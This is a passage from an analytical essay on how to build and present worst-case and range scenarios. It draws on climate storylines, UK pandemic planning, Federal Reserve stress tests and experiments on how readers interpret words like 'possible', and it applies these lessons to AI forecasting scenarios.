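Some climate researchers and planners study extreme outcomes without assuming an extreme emission pathway. The IPCC's 2021 report used low-likelihood, high-impact storylines, each of which describes one physically possible chain of events, such as an unusually fast loss of Antarctic ice, and its consequences. Researchers can agree that such a chain is possible and worth examining even if they cannot agree on its probability.

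The Thames Estuary plan, which covers London's flood defences, shows how to use such a case. Its planners considered a high-end rise in sea level, far above what they expected. They used it to check whether they could strengthen or replace the defences in time if the sea rose that fast, but did not propose to build for it immediately. They monitor conditions to decide when to move to the next step. They choose what to build first based on the expected rise, and use the high-end case to avoid building anything that can't be extended later.

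Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had neglected catastrophic warming. They could be right even if RCP8.5, which thousands of papers used, was overused. Much of the literature used extreme emissions as an input without studying an extreme outcome for society. For example, a researcher can put RCP8.5 into a crop model and report lower yields without asking whether several harvests might fail at once, or what governments would do if they did.

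In a related proposal, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Peter Stott of the British Met Office and eight colleagues called on governments to commission an international assessment of climate risks, Deutschlandfunk reports. The IPCC summarises what researchers know with most confidence, which tends to favour outcomes near the centre of the distribution. A risk assessment would start with the possible damage and then estimate how likely it is.

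### What carries over to AI

AI scenario writers can unintentionally repeat the RCP8.5 mistake. All five British scenarios assume no new British policy, which makes them baselines in roughly the climate sense. A newspaper could easily describe the most dramatic one as what will happen unless the government acts. It would help to state the policy assumption beside each scenario's name and to show that the same lack of new policy can lead to mild outcomes as well as severe ones.

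Counting published stories is also a poor way to judge how likely an outcome is. If most long AI scenarios end in catastrophe, that may only be because people who fear catastrophe are more willing to write them.

The distinction between emissions and the climate's response is roughly like the distinction in AI between what systems can do and how much harm or benefit follows. The OECD's four scenarios vary what the systems can do. A reader who assumes the middle cases are safe makes the same error as a planner who looks only at the median for the Medium scenario. For example, the British Open Frontier scenario has the lowest possible capability score but is far from harmless.

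But AI writers cannot put a range on the harm from a given level of capability, as Hausfather does for the warming from each pathway. His ranges come from 841 versions of a climate model, which researchers had checked against past warming and the heat absorbed by the oceans. AI has no equivalent of these physical models. Korinek and colleagues can calculate unemployment from assumptions about automation, but there have been no earlier waves of highly capable AI to test their model against, so a 5 to 95 per cent range for AI would mostly summarise opinion.

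AI also has a much shorter record. Pielke can compare the High scenario with more than a century of data on energy and carbon, and power stations and steelworks change slowly enough that recent trends limit what can happen over the next few decades. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect their seven scenarios to stay fairly close together until 2030. The OECD's four AI scenarios are far apart by that year, and within months one AI model had passed the software level in the slowest scenario.

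Researchers abandoned RCP8.5 after a specific assumption, the return to coal, had failed for more than a decade. Critics of a fast AI scenario likewise need to identify an assumption it depends on, such as AI speeding up AI research, and show that it is failing. The fact that RCP8.5 was exaggerated does not mean that AI's extreme scenarios must be too. So far, the clearest errors in AI scenario sets have been in the slow scenarios.

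## Worst cases set by rule in pandemic planning and bank supervision

Climate researchers could spend years arguing about how high their highest scenario should be. Emergency planners and bank supervisors have to decide sooner how bad a scenario should be, because hospitals need to know how many patients to plan for and banks need to know how much capital to hold. British emergency planners use a definition and panels of experts to decide, and the US Federal Reserve uses a published rule.

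### The British reasonable worst case

The British government keeps a classified assessment of the emergencies the country might face and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. The assessment describes a reasonable worst case for each emergency. A government guide released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains how officials write one. The department responsible first checks that the event is likely enough to include, which generally means a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year. It then consults experts and describes a "challenging yet plausible" version of the event, based on data, intelligence or past cases. Independent groups review the risks that affect many departments. Finally, officials score the harm from 0 to 5 on several scales, such as human welfare, the economy and essential services.

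The main purpose of setting worst cases by rule is to make risks comparable. If one department described a typical flood and another described the worst imaginable power cut, ministers might spend too much on generators and too little on flood defences.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk, "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". This definition doesn't set a probability below which a scenario counts as highly unlikely. One department could exclude everything less likely than 1 in 20 and another only what is less likely than 1 in 1,000, and both would be following the definition. The risks are therefore less comparable than the method makes them appear.

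For pandemic influenza, officials based the worst case on the pandemics and seasonal flu of the twentieth century. They assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die, which means 750,000 deaths in a country of 60 million. A later version for any kind of pandemic, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, uses the same percentages but gives about 840,000 deaths because the population has grown.

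A briefing for a new health secretary in 2018 put this worst case beside a 3 per cent annual chance of a pandemic. The 3 per cent figure came from counting the three pandemics of the twentieth century, whatever their severity. A minister could easily have read the briefing as giving a 3 per cent annual chance of 750,000 deaths, although most pandemics would probably kill far fewer people.

A very high infection rate combined with a very high death rate is less likely than either alone. Even so, the government's 2016 assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), warned that pandemics significantly more serious than this reasonable worst case were possible.

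### Swine flu and the 65,000 deaths

A new strain of influenza, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached Britain in April 2009. Early reports from Mexico suggested that it killed a high proportion of patients. In July the government published planning figures for the coming waves. According to Avian Flu Network's *ECDC posts the UK planning assumptions for pandemic flu* (2009), the government assumed that 30 per cent of the population would fall ill and that 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of patients would die, but could not rule out a death rate of 0.35 per cent. In a population of about 62 million, the highest rate gives 65,000 deaths.

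The Independent's *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu* reported the number as a reasonable worst case, but some journalists were less careful. Hine (2010), in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, an independent review for the British governments, found that people were left with the impression that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. By March 2010, 457 deaths had been recorded, about 1/140 of that figure.

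The government had lowered its worst case twice by then. In September it reduced the death rate to 0.1 per cent of patients, HSJ reported, which implies about 19,000 deaths. In October it cut the share of the population expected to fall ill from 30 to 12 per cent in new guidance (UK government, 2009).

A low toll does not by itself show that a worst case was badly chosen, since most worst cases should not happen. Treatment and vaccination may also have saved some lives. But the figures for milder outcomes were also too high. If 30 per cent of people had fallen ill, the 0.1 per cent death rate in the July figures would have meant about 40 times the recorded deaths. The pre-pandemic national plan covered a range of 55,500 to 750,000 deaths, and even the bottom of that range was more than 100 times the eventual toll.

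Hine attributes much of the difficulty to not knowing how many people had caught the disease. Many infected people had no symptoms, so nobody counted them, and some of the population was already immune to similar viruses. Modellers therefore could not tell what share of infected people died, and a "most likely" scenario published in July would have been little more than a guess.

By the end of the first wave the modellers had better data, and Hine judged their forecasts of the second wave very accurate. The government never used those forecasts publicly because it was still concentrating on planning assumptions, so the public heard about an improbable worst case but not the central forecast. Hine recommended that scientific advisers release their forecasts regularly, partly because a steady series would make any single figure less newsworthy.

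Hine also wanted ministers to choose openly between two responses. They could prepare for the high end of the range until evidence showed that the disease was milder, which would give the best chance of coping but could waste money and take staff away from other patients. Or they could plan for the most likely outcome and adjust as they learned more, at the risk that the disease would worsen faster than hospitals could respond. She thought that without such a choice, officials tend to assume the worst. Some of the people she interviewed felt that the response had been made to fit the plan instead of the virus, and that changing to a milder plan had been difficult.

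Williams (2010) reported that the response cost £1.2 billion, of which about £655 million had gone on preparations such as vaccine contracts and stockpiles. Hine still considered the response proportionate and effective. She objected to the phrase "reasonable worst case" because it makes an outcome sound fairly likely when it usually isn't. She asked the government to reconsider the phrase, but it was still in use in government in 2026.

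### One scenario for every pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) found a different fault in the same system. In the decade before Covid-19, the national assessments contained only two reasonable worst cases for human infectious disease.

| Assessment | Deaths, pandemic influenza | Deaths, new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
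| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, a toll between those in the two columns. But adding a third scenario with a death toll halfway between them would not have been enough, because the two scenarios also assumed different responses. Planners modelled a new disease on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003 and expected basic contact tracing to control it. The influenza scenario left out the effect of any response. Nobody considered a new disease that spread as widely as influenza but that testing, tracing and isolation might slow, and Britain had not built the capacity for those measures on the scale it needed.

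The inquiry called this reliance on a single pandemic scenario a major flaw. It also criticised planners for treating the deaths in the influenza scenario as inevitable and preparing to cope with them instead of trying to prevent them. Leaving out the government's response is a sensible way to estimate how bad an unchecked disease would be, but planners should also have written a second version in which the government acted.

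Officials had reasons for using so few scenarios. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible, told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything. She preferred to identify general capabilities and adapt them quickly, and said her unit lacked the staff to write several pandemic scenarios. Experts across the Western world had also advised that influenza was the greatest danger, and the inquiry agreed that it still is. But the inquiry's criticism does not depend on hindsight, because outbreaks of SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had already made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

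The inquiry recommended that planners consider a range of scenarios for each risk, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case, and give less weight to likelihood. Giving less weight to likelihood is the harder part, because planners who want to include unlikely disasters must still decide which ones to leave out, and that is hard to do without a rough estimate of likelihood.

Concentrating on the worst case can also delay action. Mark Sedwill, Britain's most senior civil servant when Covid-19 arrived, told the Covid inquiry that the government had been slow to act because it focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*). A later report, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), gives planning for several scenarios as the first lesson for future emergencies.

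The government has since replaced the influenza scenario with a more general one. The guide to the 2026 register describes an unknown "disease X" that makes half the population ill and gives it a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years. It says that more or fewer people could fall ill, but does not describe a milder pandemic.

### The argument over Omicron

In December 2021 the new Omicron variant of Covid-19 was spreading quickly through Britain, and the government was considering new restrictions. Fraser Nelson, editor of the *Spectator*, asked on Twitter why modellers had not included the possibility that Omicron was milder than the earlier Delta variant. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the government's modelling committee, answered that "decision-makers are only interested in scenarios where decisions have to be made", according to City AM's *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating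 Omicron is milder than Delta variant*.

Critics took this as an admission. Spiked's *Beware the modellers bearing bad news* (2021) complained that modellers seemed to produce only bad cases and worst cases, which would push governments towards extreme measures. Freedman's *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding* describes how some journalists went further and accused the modellers of trying to frighten politicians and the public into compliance.

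In *SPI-M modellers* (The Spectator, 2021), Medley and five colleagues replied that some groups had modelled a milder Omicron, and that the teams had worked to show the government the best and worst cases and those in between. The early news from South African hospitals was encouraging, but many patients there had already had Covid-19, so nobody could tell whether the variant was mild or the patients were partly immune. Britain's population was also older than South Africa's. The modellers could not say which scenario was most likely, but every scenario showed a wave of hospital admissions, from smaller than the previous winter's to many times larger. They added that the worst case usually gets the most attention.

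The reply answers the accusation of deliberate scaremongering fairly well, but it does not justify Medley's remark. A minister deciding what to do also needs to see the mild scenario, in which no action is required, because restrictions that close businesses and keep people apart may turn out to be unnecessary.

The modellers did give probabilities for some short-term results. In mid-December, SPI-M-O (2021), the modelling committee, called it "highly likely" that hospitals would be admitting 1,000 to 2,000 patients a day by the end of the year. The controversy was mostly about the months after that, for which the committee had scenarios instead of a forecast. Hospital admissions in England peaked well below their January 2021 level, near the mild end of the range that Medley and his colleagues had described, although the government added no major restrictions. The milder scenarios deserved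 more attention than they received, but that does not show that anyone could have identified them as the likely ones in December.

### Scoring pandemic scenarios

American modellers have checked their pandemic scenarios more systematically. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (Howerton et al., 2023) assessed nearly 1.8 million projections that several teams had made for the country and its states since December 2020.

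The hub's organisers usually set out four scenarios in a two-by-two matrix, and every team projected the epidemic months ahead under all four. In the summer of 2021, for example, the organisers combined high or low vaccination with a larger or smaller transmission advantage for the Delta variant.

A projection of this kind can fail because its assumptions do not hold or because the model is wrong about what follows from them. Howerton and colleagues therefore checked the assumptions and the models separately. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants the organisers had not anticipated invalidated important assumptions. While the assumptions held, the teams' combined projection was more reliable than any single model's, and its uncertainty ranges contained the actual results about as often as they were meant to.

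The models therefore projected the consequences of a scenario well, but the scenarios went out of date when something happened that neither axis covered. Using more extreme values on the two axes would not have helped much. The hub dealt with this by writing new scenarios every few months.

### The Federal Reserve's unemployment rule

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession and continue lending. The results help determine how much capital each bank must have to absorb losses, so a harsher scenario can cost a bank's shareholders a lot of money. The Federal Reserve has published a policy statement on how it designs the scenarios. For unemployment in the "severely adverse" scenario, the rule works like this:

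1. Start with the current unemployment rate.
2. Add 3 to 5 percentage points, which is about how much unemployment rose in severe American recessions after the Second World War.
3. If the result is below 10 per cent, raise the peak to at least 10 per cent in most cases.
4. Let unemployment climb to the peak over six to eight quarters.

The 10 per cent floor is the average peak of the three severe recessions before the Federal Reserve wrote the rule. The starting rate for the 2025 test was 4.1 per cent. Adding 3 to 5 points gives 7.1 to 9.1 per cent, which is below the floor, so the peak was set at 10 per cent, a rise of 5.9 points. The other two rows of the table are invented.

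| Starting rate | After adding 3 to 5 points | Peak | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 7.1–9.1% | 10% | 5.9 points |
| 6% | 9–11% | 10–11% | 4–5 points |
| 8% | 11–13% | 11–13% | 3–5 points |

The rise is largest when unemployment is low. This is deliberate, because banks tend to take more risks in good times, and a test that became easier in a boom would encourage them to take even more.

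Every bank faces the same recession, so supervisors can compare the results. The rule also makes it harder for officials to soften a scenario under pressure from banks. But it sets the recession's severity without setting its probability. A 5.9-point rise in unemployment from 4.1 per cent may be much less probable than a 3-point rise from 8 per cent, yet the policy statement treats both as severely adverse. A bank that passes has shown it can survive that recession, but nobody can convert the result into a probability that the bank will fail.

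AI scenario writers could use the same approach. A government could require every department to test its plans against, say, the loss of one in ten office jobs within two years. Officials could then compare the plans even if they disagreed about how likely the losses were. They would only have to avoid presenting the figure as a forecast.

Under the rule, the scenario for the early 2020 test had unemployment peaking at 10 per cent. By April, the pandemic had pushed the actual rate to nearly 15 per cent. The Federal Reserve then examined three further scenarios, with V-, U- and W-shaped recoveries. Large banks came through the real recession in reasonable condition, partly because the government supported households and businesses. So unemployment can far exceed its level in a worst-case scenario without bank losses also far exceeding theirs.

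A fixed scenario tests only the dangers it contains. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test assumed a recession with very low interest rates, as recessions often have. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after *rising* interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but the scenario would have been poorly suited to finding its main weakness. British planners had made a similar mistake when they used influenza to represent every pandemic. In 2024 the Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios with other kinds of stress, but the results did not affect how much capital banks had to hold.

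Banks have long complained that the models behind the stress test are secret. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing them and inviting comments on each year's scenarios in advance. Outsiders could then find mistakes more easily, but a bank that knows exactly how the test works could also arrange its business to pass without becoming safer.

### The Bank of England's central forecast

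The Bank of England had a different problem with its inflation forecasts, which focused on a central case. After inflation rose above 11 per cent in 2022, far higher than the Bank had expected, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods.

The Bank of England used to publish its forecast as a fan chart, a central line surrounded by shaded bands showing the probability of other outcomes. Critics of scenarios without probabilities ask for something close to this. But Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended dropping the charts because he thought they had weak conceptual foundations and the public paid them little attention. He wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and publish a few alternative scenarios beside it.

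A fan chart can show that inflation might be 4 per cent instead of 2, but not what would cause the difference or how the Bank would respond. A scenario can explain both. For example, if energy prices rise again, the Bank might wait for the effect to pass, but if workers and firms start to expect high inflation, it might raise interest rates. The two cases could need different policies even if inflation were the same in both for a year.

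The Bank began to follow this advice within months. From August 2024 its policymakers discussed three cases for how long high inflation might persist. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios beside its central forecast, one with weaker demand and lower inflation and one in which inflation lasted longer. Both were moderate departures from the forecast, suitable for explaining interest rate decisions. A supervisor testing whether a bank could survive a crisis would still need a much harsher scenario.

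## How readers interpret extreme and middle scenarios

In 2009 many people in Britain took the reasonable worst case of 65,000 swine flu deaths for a prediction. Wack believed managers make a different mistake and take the middle of three scenarios as the forecast. Psychologists have run experiments relevant to both mistakes, but most participants were students or online volunteers, and many questions were about simple things such as battery life. The results are therefore better evidence about how people understand words and charts than about how a minister reads a long report.

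### "Possible" often means the maximum

Teigen (2025) described to a class of students a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one prize of $1,000. He asked the students to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win…", and 80 per cent wrote $1,000, although a ticket was ten times as likely to win $100.

That was a classroom demonstration, but controlled experiments give similar results. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) showed 50 online participants a bar chart of how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted. The times ran from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, with a peak in the middle. Two similar charts covered a diet and jeans that shrink in the wash. When asked what was "possible", 73 to 77 per cent of participants chose the highest value on the chart, which only about 5 per cent of the sample had reached.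 When asked what was "certain", 76 to 80 per cent chose the lowest. The effect was very large, with a partial eta squared of 0.78, which means roughly that the choice of word explained 78 per cent of the variation in answers that other factors did not explain.

Most participants also added "up to" to the sentence about what was possible and "at least" to the one about what was certain. These sentences are reasonable, because a battery that lasts three hours has also lasted one and a half. But if the speaker leaves out "up to", a listener who has not seen the chart can be misled. In a preliminary test, 43 Norwegian students read that it was "possible" that a battery would last three hours, and on average they took this to mean a 53 per cent chance. A speaker can therefore use "possible" for a 5 per cent chance while the listener takes it to mean about 50 per cent.

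The researchers then changed the shape of the chart in two experiments, with 59 and 102 students. The table shows which values the students called "possible".

| Shape of the chart | Lowest value | Values in between | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (highest value most common) | 18% | 5% | 78% |
| Falling (lowest value most common) | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| Two peaks, the taller at the low end | 39% | 7% | 54% |
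| Two peaks, the taller at the high end | 8% | 2% | 90% |

Very few students mentioned the middle values. This made sense when a chart had two peaks, because the middle values were the rarest. But students also rarely mentioned them on the rising and falling charts, where they were more common than the values at one end.

The result was different when the outcomes had no natural order. In one question, someone wins a car from a collection in which 65 per cent are black and the rest are grey, red or white. Across four questions of this kind, 84 per cent of answers about what was "possible" named the most common outcome. If people read scenarios in the same way, they will think of the fastest scenario when they see the word "possible" in a set that runs from slow to fast. In a set with no obvious order, they may think of the scenario they already consider most likely.

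Climate forecasts produce the same effect. *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments using graphs and statements about future warming and sea levels. People used "can" for the highest values, whatever their probability, but judged outcomes that "can" happen to be fairly likely. The pattern appeared in both Norwegian and English, and with "could", "may" and "possible" as well as "can".

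In the four experiments in Juanchich and Sirota's *How much will the sea level rise?*, participants chose an extreme value in 59 per cent of the predictions they completed in words. Their beliefs about climate change did not predict who did so. Some participants also misled themselves, calling a rise of 45 centimetres "possible" when it occurred in only 10 per cent of the projections in front of them, and then putting its chance at 50 per cent.

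"Unlikely" causes the opposite problem. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* describes an experiment in which people saw projections of sea-level rise from 0.3 to 1 metre. When asked to name an "unlikely" rise, most chose a value outside the climate models' range, such as more than 1 metre. They did not often do this when the phrase was "a small probability". A scenario writer who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" may therefore lead readers to think experts have ruled it out.

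### Do people take the middle case as the forecast?

The preference for extremes depends on these words. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (2023), Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen showed 114 British residents the same kind of chart but let them choose their own wording as well as the value. The researchers discarded between a quarter and a third of the sentences because they made no sense. Of the rest, only about 15 per cent named an extreme value, and more than half named the most common one. Three further experiments also found no general preference for extremes.

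People overestimated how likely the middle value was, so a reader who settles on a central forecast may have the right number but too much confidence in it. In later experiments, participants judged middle predictions more useful and extreme ones more interesting. This fits the complaint by Britain's Omicron modellers that the worst case usually gets the most attention.

These participants saw a whole distribution, but readers of a scenario set usually see three to five stories. The experimental evidence for Wack's warning about sets of three, which McKinsey shares, is thin. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) describes the closest test, a 1987 study in which Schnaars and Topol gave people past sales figures together with an optimistic, a pessimistic and a "middle ground" scenario. The scenarios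 made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. One explanation is that people settle on a favourite scenario and discount the others, and the middle one is an obvious favourite.

That explanation is plausible, but higher confidence does not prove it. Someone who carefully averages all three scenarios may also end up close to the middle one. A better test would show one group slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and another group moderate, rapid and very rapid ones. If the second group forecast faster progress, the position of the scenarios would have influenced them. Even then, some of those readers might be reasoning sensibly, because a writer's choice of scenarios is a clue to what the writer thinks likely.

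Readers' tendency to lean towards the middle scenario does little harm if the writer has placed that scenario at the median and says so. It matters more when the scenario has no stated probability, as with Anthropic's "substantial" case.

### What readers see inside a range

Many forecasts give a range, such as growth of 1 to 6 per cent, instead of a set of cases. The range doesn't show which values are more likely. In three studies, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015, *At Home on the Range?*) found that people vary substantially in the distributions they imagine behind such ranges. Teigen (2022, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*), in a review that draws on this work, concludes that readers often seem to think all values in a range are equally likely.

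*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that people who were good with numbers made more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to treat the values in a range as about equally likely.

Readers who treat every value in a range as equally likely will overestimate the chance of values near the top and overlook the chance of values above it. Under the Medium scenario in the 2026 climate scenarios, Hausfather's median for warming in 2100 is 2.9 °C, and his 5–95 per cent range is 2.2 to 3.9 °C. The chance of more than 3.9 °C is therefore 5 per cent. If the upper half of the distribution is roughly lognormal, the chance of warming between 3.5 and 3.9 °C is about 10 per cent. A reader who spreads all the probability evenly over the range will put the chance of more than 3.9 °C at zero and the chance of 3.5 to 3.9 °C at 24 per cent.

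Readers seem to treat the ends of a range as sharp limits. According to Teigen's review, people judge any outcome inside the range as correctly predicted, even one exactly at the edge, and judge outcomes just outside it as much less accurately predicted. They ignore how confident the forecaster was. People who write ranges also neglect the confidence level. Software developers estimating how long tasks would take gave equally wide ranges whether researchers asked for 50, 75 or 90 per cent confidence.

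People can also interpret an ambiguous range in the way that suits them. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which readers' motives affected the distribution they imagined behind such a range. Someone who wants strict rules for AI could focus on the top of a range of job losses, and someone who sells AI could focus on the bottom, without either disputing the figures.

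Readers may trust a complete range more than a worst-case scenario, as people did in a 2019 study of climate predictions that Teigen cites. Everyone in the study also saw a most likely value, so the difference came from adding the lower end.

### Detail can make a story seem more likely

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that one in ten office workers will lose their jobs by 2030. The chance that this happens *because* two AI companies start a price war cannot be more than 5 per cent, since a price war is only one of several possible causes. Yet the second description may seem more likely because it gives a cause. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error, judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, the conjunction fallacy. Scenarios combine many events, so readers can easily make this error, as Morgan and Keith warned in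 their review of energy forecasts.

Goodwin and colleagues mention evidence that people find scenarios more plausible when they have written them themselves, and that writing scenarios reduces overconfidence. The added plausibility could help in a planning workshop, where the aim is to make managers take an unfamiliar future seriously, but it also makes writers poor judges of how likely their own scenarios are.

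### Why scenarios can help some forecasters and harm others

People are usually overconfident about uncertain quantities. If they try to give a range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing next year's oil price, for example, the range tends to be too narrow. In a 1993 paper, Schoemaker concluded that the psychological benefit of scenario planning appears to come from using other biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract this overconfidence. A detailed story about very expensive oil may seem more likely than it should, and a reader who believes it will widen the range. Two of Schoemaker's experiments tested how scenarios affect people's ranges, and another two tested whether people's beliefs were consistent with each other.

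The two errors cancel only if they happen to be about the same size, and a vivid enough set of scenarios could make someone's range too wide.

Goodwin and colleagues found no such benefit in their own experiment. They asked 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey to forecast the next week's demand for six phones and tablets. Each student saw charts of demand over the previous 20 weeks. The researchers had generated the figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

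One group of students saw only the charts. A second group also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read strongly worded versions. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described good reviews and a helpful economy, while the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

Students who saw only the charts were wrong by 16.9 units on average. Errors were about 40 per cent larger among students also given scenarios, at 24.3 units with mild scenarios and 23.4 with strong ones. These are large effects, of 1.0 and 0.8 standard deviations. A commercial forecasting program given only the charts was wrong by 10.7 units.

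The scenarios made students rely even more on the latest week's figure. For the phone with the supplier dispute, demand averaged about 122 over the 20 weeks but was only 99 in the last week. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical student who saw only the chart would forecast about 99, as if demand would stay that low. A typical student who also saw the scenarios would forecast about 92. The researchers suggest that students accepted the scenario that matched the latest figure and discounted the other, so the two opposing scenarios did not balance each other.

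The scenarios did not make students less overconfident either. Each student estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5 per cent of their forecast, and the researchers used this to calculate how much variation the student expected. In 402 of 408 cases the student expected too little, with no significant difference between the groups. Yet students who read scenarios rated them about 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting. Positive reviews from readers are therefore weak evidence that a scenario set helped them.

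The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Schoemaker was interested in the width of people's ranges, while in the 2019 experiment scenarios harmed people's single best forecasts. A pair of scenarios could widen a range and also shift its centre in the wrong direction.

That doesn't explain why the students' overconfidence didn't fall. One likely reason is that they made a single forecast first. Goodwin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that doing so increases overconfidence, perhaps because people start from their forecast and adjust too little. The charts may also have mattered, because the latest figure gave students a reason to prefer one scenario. A manager thinking about a distant future, with no chart to extrapolate, might find it harder to dismiss either scenario.

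The experiment's design also put scenarios at a disadvantage, because nothing in them affected demand. The true average stayed at 125 regardless of the supplier dispute they described, so paying attention to them could only make the students' forecasts worse. In a real company, ignoring a supplier dispute could be a serious mistake. The experiment shows that scenarios can distort how people read stable data, but it doesn't show that scenarios are useless when conditions are changing.

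Readers of AI scenarios are thinking about a long-term future that may differ greatly from the past, which is where scenarios should be most useful. But they also have a latest observation, the most recent model release. If they behave like the students, they will discount the slow scenario after an impressive release and the fast one after a disappointing release.

Seeing one scenario can also affect how people interpret its opposite. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock index on the assumption that a given scenario came true. People made more extreme forecasts if they had also seen the opposite scenario. This is an error, because what would happen in a boom doesn't depend on whether someone has also described a slump. A writer who pairs a utopia with a catastrophe may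 therefore make each seem more extreme than it would on its own.

### How to present a scenario set

The experiments give the most support to changes in wording. The figures in this table are invented.

| Wording | How readers may take it | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment could reach 12 per cent. | The chance is about even. | There is a 5 per cent chance that unemployment will reach 12 per cent or more. |
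| A catastrophe is unlikely. | Experts have ruled it out. | There is a small probability of a catastrophe, about 2 per cent. |
| Growth will be 1 to 6 per cent a year. | All these values are equally likely, and nothing else can happen. | Growth is as likely to be above 2.5 per cent as below it. There is a 10 per cent chance of less than 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of more than 6. |

The alternatives will not remove every misunderstanding. When Juanchich and Sirota put numbers beside the words, people chose fewer extreme values for low and medium probabilities but not for high ones. No format they tried consistently closed the gap between how often an outcome occurred in the projections and how likely people thought it was.

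Writers who use standard likelihood labels should base them on how readers already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this for climate science, with four phrases that together cover the whole range of probabilities. Readers understood these phrases better than the IPCC's official list. A glossary definition may not change how people understand a familiar word. Teigen's review mentions a medical scale on which any risk above 1 per cent counts as "high", although students and even doctors take "high risk" to mean about 40 to 50 per cent.

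Readers can also take labels as advice. In an experiment that Teigen describes, participants decided whether to recommend a new treatment to a patient with migraine. Nearly all recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30 to 35 per cent. When participants were given a number instead of a phrase, 58 per cent recommended the treatment. A government that wants to inform readers without steering them should therefore print the number, and could add the chance that the event will not happen.

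Advice on how many scenarios to use still comes from practice. No experiment described here compares three scenarios with four, so McKinsey's minimum of four is a reasonable habit with little evidence behind it. Adding scenarios also has a drawback, because readers tend to divide the probability equally among the scenarios listed. A writer who has a central forecast should probably label it and give its probability, whether the set has three scenarios or five. Readers will look for a central forecast even if the writer leaves it out, since people who make predictions in their own words tend to predict the middle.

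Neutral names do not solve the problem. Students in the demand experiment read about "Scenario A" and "Scenario B" and still seem to have discounted the one that didn't match the latest figure. The argument for descriptive names such as "Slow Burn" is practical, since they are easier to remember and don't label a scenario as the best or worst that could happen. Writers should still avoid names that sound like forecasts, as "business as usual" did for RCP8.5.

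There is even less evidence about how the order of scenarios affects readers. In the experiment with the cars, people gave similar answers whether the list started with the most common colour or the rarest, but a list of colours is very different from a series of long scenarios. Putting the central scenario first might give readers a reference point for the extremes, or it might encourage them to stop reading. Writers could test this by giving two groups the scenarios in different orders and comparing the results.

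Plotting the distribution beside the stories should help, because the chart shows which values are common and that the tails continue beyond the stated range. Part of the case for a chart comes from experiments in which readers interpreted bare ranges in very different ways. But bad wording can still mislead readers who have a chart. People in the battery experiments had one in front of them when they chose the rarest values as "possible". Writers should mark each scenario's position on the chart and print its probability next to it. If the scenarios differ in several ways, the chart can show only one of them, such as unemployment.

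Writers can test a draft before publishing it by showing it to a few dozen people from the intended audience and asking how likely each scenario is and which one the writer expects. If many readers name a scenario the writer considers improbable, the wording needs to change, even if those readers say the document was clear and useful.

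## What extreme AI scenarios do to their audiences

Most experiments on how people read scenarios have used scenarios about batteries, phones or sea levels. A few studies have used messages about AI, and they bear on a dispute about extreme scenarios. Critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms or frightens them into giving up, while defenders reply that moderate scenarios lull people into ignoring real dangers. Researchers have tested the distraction claim fairly directly, but have much less evidence on fear and almost none on complacency.

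### Headlines about catastrophe

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords likewise said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the *Nature* editorial and answers that dismissing extreme possibilities is poor risk management.

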